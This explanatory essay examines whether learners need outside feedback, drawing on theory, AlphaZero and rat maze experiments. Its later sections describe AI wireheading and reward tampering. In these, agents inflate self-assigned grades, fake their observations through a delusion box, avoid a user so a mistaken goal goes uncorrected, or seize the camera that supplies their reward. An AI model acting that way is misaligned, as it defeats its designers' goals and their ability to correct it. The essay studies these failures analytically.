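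One might expect a learner to need a steady supply from outside, and some earlier work assumed that the outside share of each round's data had to stay above some fixed minimum. Zenil and colleagues show that this is more than necessary. In their model, *P* is the true distribution of text, *Q*ₜ is the model's distribution and *α*ₜ is the outside share at round *t*:

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ*P* + (1 − *α*ₜ)*Q*ₜ.

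Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − *α*ₜ. The gap will still close even if the outside share shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares sum to infinity.

Suppose real text uses a word 60% of the time in some context, and the model starts by using it 20% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after 99 rounds is 0.4 points and keeps shrinking. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64, half of the gap never closes, and the model levels off at using the word 40% of the time.

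Those figures assume unlimited samples. With finite samples, Zenil and colleagues' guarantee that the error vanishes also requires the number of samples per round, multiplied by the outside share, to grow without limit, so that the correction outweighs the noise. The outside material is ordinary text with no scores attached. The result therefore supports the information claim but not the reward claim.

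### When the answer is already there but hard to find

These limits apply to the amount of information and don't account for the computation needed to extract it. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. The data processing inequality places no limit on learning the best move, because mutual information measures how much uncertainty is removed, and a reasoner that knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty to remove. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero before and after training.

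Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a search. In a version with cups, somebody hides a ball under one of eight cups, so its position is worth three bits of information. A learner with time to lift only four cups gains two bits on average, and one that lifts more cups gains more, although all three bits were available from the start.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general reply. Classical information theory implies that a fixed calculation can't add information to its input, yet people learn new things by calculating. The paper attributes this conflict to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. It proposes another measure, *epiplexity*, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from some data. One can estimate it roughly by training a network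 on the data and adding up how far the loss is above its final value at each training step. The estimate is low for data that the network learns immediately, and also for pure noise, because the loss never falls.

They tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result. The three rules they tried were about equally short. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted everything there was to predict. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving as they used more computation, because a few lines of code had turned random starting rows into complicated but partly predictable patterns, which gave the models plenty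 to learn.

AlphaZero, which Finzi and colleagues use as a test case, shows how far such learning can go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules and no human games. Its network takes a position and produces two things, a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The weights start out random, and each round of learning goes as follows:

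1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has seldom tried.
2. The search gives every move a new probability, according to how often the simulations chose it. The program picks its move from these probabilities, for both players.
3. When the game ends, the rules score it as −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those of the search.

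In chess it overtook Stockfish, then the computer champion, after four hours of training. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Most of AlphaZero's feedback comes from its own network. The policy chooses every move in every training game, and the search relies heavily on the network's forecasts. But the rules of the game determine what position follows each move, when the game ends and who wins, and no move can change those rules. The program also cannot gain by deliberately playing badly against itself, because it plays both sides and its two scores always add up to zero.

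So the rules provide feedback that the policy cannot control, even though they are stored inside the machine as a short piece of code. Once someone had typed them in, AlphaZero could learn without new information from outside the machine, and the same is true of similar problems. The learning still uses results that the policy has not determined, as the information claim requires. This works only when the learner already has a description that settles the answer. The two-button learner has no such description, so two copies of it could not find out which button is good, however long they discussed the buttons.

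### Problems sorted by their feedback

The theory of *partial monitoring* establishes how much feedback is enough for learning to act in a large class of problems. In each of *T* rounds, the learner picks an action while an opponent or the world determines the outcome. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the learner sees. The learner knows both tables in advance, but in each round it sees only the signal, not the outcome or the loss.

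The measure of success is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner does as well as if it had known the best action from the start. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, proved that the best regret guarantee that holds for every sequence of outcomes takes one of only four forms. They left out some cases in which certain actions can tie for best but are never the only best action. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, covered those cases and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

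Lattimore and Szepesvári use a spam filter as an example. The filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam" and loses 1 for each mistake, but nobody tells it when it has made one. It can also answer "don't know", which loses *c* and reveals whether the email was spam. The problem can fall into any of the four classes, depending on the value of *c* and whether the filter is allowed to give that answer. The figures for a million emails leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

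| Class | Growth of regret | After a million emails | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | √*T* | 1,000 | "Don't know" costs something, up to ½ |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 | "Don't know" costs more than ½ |
| Hopeless | *T* | 1,000,000 | There is no "don't know" |

When "don't know" carries no penalty, the filter can give that answer every time without learning anything. The threshold is ½ because a filter that guesses at random loses ½ per email on average. When the penalty is above ½, "don't know" is never the best answer, so the filter gives it only to get information.

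In the two-button problem, a learner cannot find out which button is good if the same green light comes on after every press. If a coin toss decided which button is good, every policy presses the bad one half the time on average, so its expected regret after *T* presses is *T*/2. More practice, a larger network or a better algorithm would not help. Replacing the light with a grade that the learner types in would not help either, because the grade doesn't depend on which button is good.

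Bartók and colleagues also show that a game's class depends on whether and how the learner can estimate the difference in loss between actions that compete to be best. The game is easy if the signals from those actions are enough, hard if the learner must also take some clearly worse action, and hopeless if no combination of signals is enough.

Bartók and colleagues allow the signals to be anything the learner can tell apart, so coloured lights would do as well as numbers. One of their examples is a shop that sets a price for each customer and sees only whether the customer buys. If the shop sells something for £5 to a customer who would have paid £8, it doesn't find out how much it lost. It can still learn to set good prices, with regret of the order *T*^(2/3).

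This counts against the reward claim insofar as that claim is about signals. The shop learns how to act without receiving any signal of how well it did. But it relies on the loss table, which specifies in advance how bad each result would be. A system without such a table, or some other built-in goal, could see every outcome perfectly and have no reason to prefer one action to another. The theory therefore still requires a goal, but a designer only has to supply it once.

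### Learning with no "wrong"

Another part of the reward claim is that feedback must be negative as well as positive. A theorem about language learning that Mark Gold proved in 1967 seems to support this. In Gold's setting, a language is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. An adversary presents strings from the true language one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the true language. It never sees a string marked as outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

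Gold proved that no learner can succeed at this in general. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses whole numbers in place of sentences. A simplified version needs only these candidate languages: "all whole numbers", "all from 0 up", "all from −1 up", "all from −2 up", and so on. The adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues until the learner guesses "from 0 up". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that was the true language. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then does the same from −2, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the true language is "all whole numbers", but the learner never stops changing its guess.

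A more cautious learner could avoid this by guessing "all whole numbers" from the start, but it would then fail whenever the true set was narrower, because no valid example can contradict a guess that is too broad. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the same problem for a learner that works through a list of candidate languages in order. If the learner reaches a language that contains all of the true one plus more, it stays there.

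Negative examples remove the difficulty. Suppose somebody goes through all the strings and marks each as valid or invalid. The learner can then always name the first candidate on its list that fits every mark so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one misclassifies some string, so the learner rules it out once that string is marked. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually settles on the truth. These marks are negative information, but they are not punishment, because they describe strings rather than the learner's actions.

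Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, without naming the language. It still sees only valid examples and gets no feedback on its output. They proved that a single algorithm works for every list of candidate languages, in the sense that everything it produces from some point on is new and valid. This is easy with the whole numbers, because the learner can add one to the largest number so far. The result is valid whichever candidate is true, so the learner never needs to find out which one it is.

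*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises how the general algorithm works. The learner crosses out every candidate language that lacks a string it has seen. It then goes down the list of surviving candidates and keeps one only if it lies inside all the survivors above it. Finally, it produces a new string from the last language it has kept among the first n candidates on the original list, where n is the number of examples so far. Eventually the true language joins those it keeps and stays there. Any language it keeps further down the list lies inside the true language, so strings from that language also belong to the true one.

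The algorithm succeeds by giving up breadth. For example, the learner that always adds one never produces a number smaller than the largest it has seen, even when many smaller numbers are valid. In general, the algorithm may draw on a smaller and smaller part of the language. It may also produce invalid strings early on, before it has crossed out enough candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare these failings to the loss of variety and the confident invention of falsehoods in AI models. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they left open whether every such algorithm has to give up breadth.

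Together, the two theorems suggest that a system can learn to produce correct language without ever being told that something is wrong, but might not learn exactly where the boundary between correct and incorrect lies. Both concern what is possible eventually, with unlimited computation. They assume that the learner starts with a list of candidates containing the right answer, and that an adversary may present the examples in the most misleading order. Real text has stable frequencies, so the absence of a kind of string is evidence that it isn't allowed. Suppose the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", and that under the first candidate half of all strings would have odd length. The chance of seeing twenty even-length strings in a row would then be about one in a million under the first candidate, so such a run would be strong evidence for the second.

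A language model can get this kind of evidence from its ordinary training loss. Its probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so when a positive example raises the probability of the word that came next, it lowers the combined probability of all the others, even though nobody has marked them as wrong.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding 100 to both grades made no difference to the two-button learner, once the point of comparison also rose by 100. The same is true of many other problems. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, use the fact that subtracting the same number from every action's loss for a given outcome leaves regret unchanged, because regret compares the learner with the best action and the subtraction affects both equally.

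Common training methods for language models have this property built in. In the method that Wang and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the differences are +0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. Adding 10 to every reward would also raise the average by 10, so the differences would stay the same. If a model gave all its own answers full marks, the differences would be zero, and the rewards wouldn't change the model.

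The same holds for tasks that go on forever. Learners in such tasks usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor *γ* below 1 for each step of delay. Adding *c* to every reward then adds

*c* + *γc* + *γ*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *γ*)

to the value of every policy. With *c* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, every policy gains 10, so the best one remains the best.

The exception is a task that the learner can end early. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it reaches the exit, with no discounting. A route of 5 steps earns −5 and one of 20 steps earns −20, so the robot should take the short one. Adding 2 to every reward makes the short route earn +5 and the long one +20, so the best policy becomes wandering around the maze forever. The best policy changes because leaving the maze amounts to getting 0 for every step from then on, and the shift doesn't raise those zeros.

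In such a task the sign of the reward matters, but the designer could still avoid negative rewards. If the robot gets nothing along the way and +1 for reaching the exit, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the short route is worth 0.66 and the long one 0.14, so the robot again does better by taking the short route.

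## Mathematical results on a learner that controls its feedback

Suppose the two-button problem has a third button, C, that only writes the top grade, 1, into the learner's memory. A learner that presses C is *wireheading*. With a perfect grader, C has no advantage because the good button also earns 1. With the grader that is right 90% of the time, the good button earns 0.9 on average and C earns 1, so the learner gets the highest measured reward by always pressing C. Pressing C gives the learner no information about which of the other two buttons is good.

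Wireheading is narrower than *reward hacking*, which covers any exploitation of a badly chosen reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race. The game counted the points correctly, and the mistake was to reward points instead of winning. Wireheading would have meant changing the score in the game's memory. The program still had to learn to steer the boat to score points, which a learner that can write its own score doesn't need to do.

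### When manipulation pays best

David Africa and Hans Ting prove a short lemma about this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* It has four conditions:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner discounts later rewards by a factor *γ*.
- One action, the manipulation, always earns 1 on average.
- No action aimed at the task earns more than *r* on average, where *r* is below 1.
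- The manipulation is available in every situation.

The proof compares two plans. A learner that manipulates at every step earns 1 / (1 − *γ*) in total, which is the most any policy can earn because no reward exceeds 1. A learner that spends the first step on the task, and then does the best it can, earns at most *r* on that step and at most *γ* / (1 − *γ*) afterwards. Since 1 / (1 − *γ*) equals 1 + *γ* / (1 − *γ*), the first plan earns at least 1 − *r* more than the second.

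If a hard task has *r* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10. One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, which is at least 0.8 less. A learner that never manipulated would earn at most 2 in total.

The fourth condition matters most for the claim about control. If a program could reach the score counter only after finishing ten levels of a game, the best policy might include learning to finish them. The lemma also concerns the policy that earns the most reward, and doesn't show that training will find it.

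Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that writes an answer and then a grade, with the grade as its reward. They later tested this case experimentally. A grade of 1 earns the most reward whether the answer is good or nonsense. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, but it doesn't predict that the answers will get worse, only that the model gets no extra reward for improving them. Button C is more damaging because the learner can press only one button at a time, so it has to abandon the task to press C.

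### Why learning about the task stops

In a common family of training methods, called policy-gradient methods, each update is proportional to the reward minus a running average of past rewards. In the version that Africa and Ting use, the average keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step and takes the rest from the new reward. Suppose it starts at 0 and every reward from then on is 1. The average climbs to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and after *n* steps the difference between reward and average is

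1 − (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.9ⁿ.

This difference is below 0.1 after 22 steps and below 0.01 after 44. All the differences from the start add up to 10, so even endless training would produce updates with the same total size as ten full-sized ones. Those updates also contain no information about the task.

The same thing happens to a learner that has mastered its task and gets a reward of 1 every time, but this does no harm because nothing is left to learn. A wireheading learner stops learning about the task at whatever level it had reached. It has still learned that C gives reward, and if it also trains on predicting what its sensors will show, the prediction loss continues to correct it.

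How much it learns first depends on the rewards. Suppose A is the good button and the learner starts by pressing all three equally often. With the grader that is right 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 1 for C, or 0.67 overall. A and C are both above the overall average, so training at first makes them more likely and B less likely. A starts to become less likely only after B has become rare enough for the overall average to pass 0.9. On a harder task, where the average reward is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, the overall average starts at 0.4, so A becomes less likely from the start.

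### An agent that can write its own observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to manipulate their feedback if they were as intelligent as possible. Their agents have unlimited computing power, weigh every computable world that fits their experience, and take the action with the highest expected value. A *delusion box* between each agent and the world runs any program the agent gives it and can replace anything the agent observes, including the reward. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

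| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

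The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it gives the box probability *P* of existing, using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most 1 if the box doesn't exist and *r̄* if it does, where *r̄* is the average reward the agent expects without the box. The agent will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r̄*), and may use it at a lower *P*. This threshold is 56% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.2 without the box and 91% for one that expects 0.9.

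Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent doesn't lose its ability to reason or to observe the world, because it replaces only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, blind themselves. The reward-seeking agent may also have a reason to learn more, because if the world can damage its program, it has to survive to keep its reward at 1. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent that aims only to survive. Knowing about dangers helps the agent survive, but trying to survive can also end its exploration. Suppose the world deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent will eventually stop taking that action, so it will never find out if the danger later passes.

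The knowledge-seeking agent is evidence against a strong version of the control claim. It can make itself observe anything, but it keeps learning about the world because an observation it wrote itself can't rule out any theory of what lies beyond the box. However, it can't change the formula that measures how much it has learned. If it could set that measurement directly, the same problem would arise as with button C.

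These results are about ideal agents, and Ring and Orseau present them as arguments rather than strict theorems. They also assume that each agent has already explored enough to think the box probably exists, so it has learned a lot before it manipulates anything.

Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that designers can avoid the problem by defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of over its observations. An agent that wants a clean house and knows the house is dirty gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a clean one. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But an agent that has just started learning doesn't have an accurate model yet, and it can build one only from observations it hasn't faked.

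### When any reward may be false

A learner can also receive false rewards without trying to cheat. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Their framework, like Kumar and colleagues' formula, separates the true reward from the reward the robot observes. Regret is the true reward the robot failed to collect.

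They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no policy can guarantee much. Suppose the robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. At least two worlds fit this:

| | True reward in the shower | True reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| World 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Each true reward in World 2 is 1 minus the corresponding reward in World 1. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 100. The best policies would have collected 60 in World 1 and 100 in World 2, a total of 160. The robot falls short of this total by 60, so it must fall short by at least 30 in one of the worlds. The worst possible robot falls short by 60 in a single world. The general theorem is that any policy's worst-case regret, meaning its largest shortfall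 in any one world, is at least half that of the worst policy.

This extends the earlier problem, in which a grader might be usually right or usually wrong, to a whole environment. As before, the theorem does not depend on who or what corrupted the signal, so it supports the claim about information more directly than the claim about control.

The problem remains even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two situations give false rewards, good rewards are plentiful and the agent can go anywhere. An agent that maximises observed reward still does almost as badly as possible, and so does one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. With ten situations that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. Like the robot, which learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, these agents never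 get evidence that their sensor is faulty.

The solution is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the learner find out about one situation while it is in another. For example, the robot might read a person's assessment of showers while it is in the kitchen. Suppose there are two places, and the learner knows that at most one of them corrupts its information. If it is told in both places that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can be sure that this is true, because any other answer would require both places to be corrupt. An ordinary reward learner gets information about each place only while it is there. If it sees the same 0 and 1, three answers remain possible: both places could be worth 0, both could be worth 1, or the observed rewards could be right.

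More generally, if at most *q* places corrupt the information, the learner can find the true reward of any situation it can observe from a known safe place or from more than 2*q* places. With *q* = 1, three places are enough, because at least two will give the true reward and the learner can accept the majority's value. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average regret of an agent aiming at true reward shrinks to zero.

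This suggests a weaker and more plausible claim about control. A learner that can corrupt part of its feedback can still learn if enough of the feedback is beyond its control and it knows roughly how much. The proof covers faults that depend on where the learner is, but not a human judge who makes the same mistake everywhere.

### The best policy and the one that training finds

The lemma and the delusion box describe policies that maximise reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that policy-gradient training has no general tendency to produce such policies. On this view, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at recognising and collecting rubbish. If it later works out that pressing a button would also deliver reward, its training has given it no inclination to press the button.

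Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will converge on the best policy if it explores thoroughly. Turner observes that if the theorems' conditions held for people, and an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, they would inevitably learn to travel there and take it. Real learners can't try everything, and many would destroy themselves if they did.

Now suppose button C works only after the learner has pressed a particular sequence of twenty As and Bs. Random pressing produces that sequence about once in a million attempts, so 10,000 random attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding it. But the learner settles on the good button after only about ten presses and rarely presses the other one after that, so training will almost certainly never reinforce C, even though C is still part of the best policy. Real software can contain such sequences. *Reward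 Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game.

Turner's argument doesn't cover a beginner that presses C one time in three. He considers an AI that hits the reward button while exploring early in training, and he proposes keeping the button away from it until it can predict what the button does. This is close to the control claim for the early stages of learning. He also says he hasn't analysed language models that receive reward training after learning from text. Such a model has read about reward before it receives any, so training could strengthen plans about reward that it already has.

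### Judging a plan by present goals

Another reply is that, while an ordinary reward maximiser predicts how much reward it will receive, a planning agent can instead predict what the world will be like and score that prediction with its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the reward function then gets no credit for the higher rewards that the new function would produce. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea, a precise version of Yudkowsky's "Uh oh", into a set of results with stated assumptions.

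The paper's example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers intend a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the installed reward function has the signs the wrong way round. If the agent meets its user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that flip either sign. Three kinds of agent behave differently:

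- An ordinary reward maximiser sets both signs to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area it receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.
- A planner that uses its present reward function, and foresees that a changed function would change its later behaviour, leaves the tiles alone. It also avoids the user, and goes on collecting rocks.
- A planner that ignores this effect on its later behaviour has no reason to touch the tiles or to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

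Both planners could take control of the feedback signal but have no reason to, which counts against the idea that access alone ruins a learner. But the planner that foresees the change also protects a mistaken goal from correction. During development, this could be almost as damaging as wireheading, because the agent would never learn what its designers wanted.

The results hold only if the agent can already predict the consequences of its actions and its reward function has no effects of its own on the world. If the reward function did have such effects, an agent might, for example, change it to convince others that it will cooperate.

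The same paper considers agents that treat a user's instructions as evidence about the intended reward. Such an agent has reason to make the evidence more informative and doesn't need protection from its own tampering. In the grid, it would go to the user as soon as possible. But it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's instructions relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship in advance, and the agent can't check it.

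### Whether intelligence comes first

Alexander's chess program is already intelligent by the time it seizes control of the counter, unless the counter is easy to reach. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the same order of events in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, although they were concerned with danger to people. They argue that an agent can't tell a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

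Cohen and Hutter gave an example in The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. All past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A sufficiently advanced agent would test which of the two numbers determines its reward, perhaps by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, so it would then work to control what the camera sees.

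To do this, the agent has to think of both explanations, design an experiment that distinguishes between them and judge that the experiment is worth the risk. It would not become less capable afterwards. Cohen and Hutter expect it to use ever more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, which would take a lot of knowledge. None of this is certain, because the case for catastrophe rests on six assumptions, which Cohen counts in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. But the argument describes an agent that became intelligent before it took control of its feedback. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* likewise refers to the "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" of AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs.

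Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest the opposite in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, where they write that a reward maximiser may wirehead and "may not be able to become superintelligent". They make the second claim because, they say, such an agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This limitation belongs to a particular design and would apply even if the agent never touched its reward. They are also discussing machines far more intelligent than people, so an agent could fall short of that and still be intelligent.

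### Learners that rewrite themselves

A learner might leave its feedback alone and change how it learns, for example by enlarging its network, writing itself new tools or replacing its training rule. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such changes preserve the ability to learn from examples.

Their answer depends on *capacity*, meaning how many different patterns a family of prediction rules can fit. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label with every possible combination of yes and no. Suppose a learner labels points on a line "yes" wherever a formula is positive and "no" elsewhere. If the formula is linear, its sign can change only once, so the learner can label two points in any way but can't label three points yes, no, yes. The VC dimension of linear formulas is therefore 2. A polynomial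 of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, which gives a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

The higher a learner's capacity, the less its fit to past examples indicates how well it will predict new ones. If coin tosses determine the labels of ten points, a polynomial of degree 9 can match all ten, but it will do no better than chance on an eleventh. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the examples it has seen may accept every increase without getting any better at predicting new ones.

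The theorem concerns the family of all rules that a self-modifying learner could reach. For any chosen accuracy, some finite number of examples is enough to learn reliably, whatever their source, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is *K*, a standard result limits how far the error on *m* examples can be from the true error, for all the rules at once. This limit is roughly proportional to √(*K*/*m*). If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples the family can fit arbitrary labels on some larger set of points, so no number of examples is enough for every source.

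Limiting the capacity of each version of the learner doesn't necessarily limit the capacity of the learner as a whole. A version with only one fixed rule has no capacity, but a learner that can switch between an unlimited number of such versions might fit any data.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two gates that every change must pass:

1. *Validation.* The new version must make fewer errors on separate examples, by a margin of at least 2*ε* + *τ*. Here *ε* is the most by which an error rate measured on those examples is likely to be wrong, and *τ* is the smallest improvement worth accepting.
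2. *Capacity.* The new version must stay inside a family of rules whose total capacity has a fixed limit. Someone must choose that family before looking at the separate examples, and the limit can be higher when there is more training data.

Suppose *ε* is 0.02 and *τ* is 0.01, so the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the old version's true error is at least 0.28 and the new version's is at most 0.27, so the true error falls by at least 0.01. Because every accepted change lowers the true error by at least that much, a learner that starts with a true error of 0.30 can accept at most twenty changes if the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 0.10.

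The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and learning can still succeed without one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often do well where worst-case theory guarantees little. Their theorem assumes that the examples come from a fixed source and that the learner doesn't influence which ones it gets. It therefore shows that even an outside signal the learner can't control doesn't guarantee learning if the learner's capacity can grow without limit.

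The two gates also have to stay in place, because a learner that could edit them might loosen them whenever they blocked a change that looked beneficial. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the same limit on capacity. They acknowledge that the last option raises the question of what would protect that requirement from being changed, and they don't claim to have solved it.

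## Evidence from animals and people

Theorems about ideal learners don't show how real learners develop. Researchers know animals better than any other real learners, and experimenters can withhold an animal's reward, let the animal control it, or remove part of the system that produces it.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

Many behaviourists thought that a rat learns its way through a maze because food strengthens the responses that led to it. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested this by delaying the food for some rats. He ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, one from the third day and one from the seventh. Until then, the two later groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

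*Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review by Croake (1973), describes maze experiments in which some rats found no food until the seventh day. By then they were still making as many wrong turns into blind alleys as on the first day. Once they had found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had found it all along. Blodgett called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it.

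In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment with more rats and a harder maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* shows their errors over 17 days. Errors fell steadily among the rats that always found food, but only a little among those that never did. The rats that first found food on day 11 improved dramatically on day 12, and Ormrod (2008) notes that they later did better than the rats that had always found it.

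The rats that were first fed late in the experiment improved a lot after one meal. Fourteen junctions with two ways out allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different routes, and a rat that chose at random would take seven wrong turns on average, even if it never repeated a mistake. A rat can learn from a meal at the end where the food is, but not which of its turns were right. Rats fed from the start needed many meals to do as well, so the late-fed rats must have learned much of the route while they were getting no food for it. Tolman concluded that they had built up a *cognitive map*, a picture of the maze that they could use for whatever they later wanted.

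### Whether something else rewarded the rats

Some behaviourists replied that the rats had received rewards nobody had counted. An experimenter took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have been a relief, and getting out of a blind alley may be rewarding in itself. Croake describes a 1951 experiment in which Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. The rats came to avoid the blind alleys anyway, and the two psychologists concluded that escape from a blind alley was the reward. This could also explain why Tolman and Honzik's rats that were never fed in the maze improved a little.

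Other experiments are harder to explain by hidden rewards. In 1940 the psychologist Buxton let rats explore a maze for three nights. He put them in and took them out at various points, so that leaving the maze had no special connection with the food box. He then gave each rat a few bites of food in that box and moved the rat to the start. The rats that had explored could find their way back to the box.

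Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt put rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a Y-shaped maze, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days each rat made two runs a day to each side, and after every run it went back to a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right. The company of other rats may well have rewarded every run, but it rewarded left and right equally, so it can't explain why hungry and thirsty rats chose differently. But Croake reports that when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst the next day, the rats did not switch sides.

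In an experiment by Tolman and Henry Gleitman, rats learned that both arms of a T-shaped maze ended in a box with food. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Back in the maze two hours later, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box, although nobody had ever punished them for turning toward it. They seem to have combined what they knew of the maze with what they had just learned about the box, much as Yudkowsky's imaginary AI combines its goal with a new belief after a fall.

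Curiosity could still have made exploring rewarding throughout. But a curious rat would enjoy a new blind alley as much as the right path, so its enjoyment explains why it explored but not what it remembered. It learned the layout by seeing, smelling and touching the maze. These experiments therefore suggest that learning needs outside information, but that not all of it has to come as reward.

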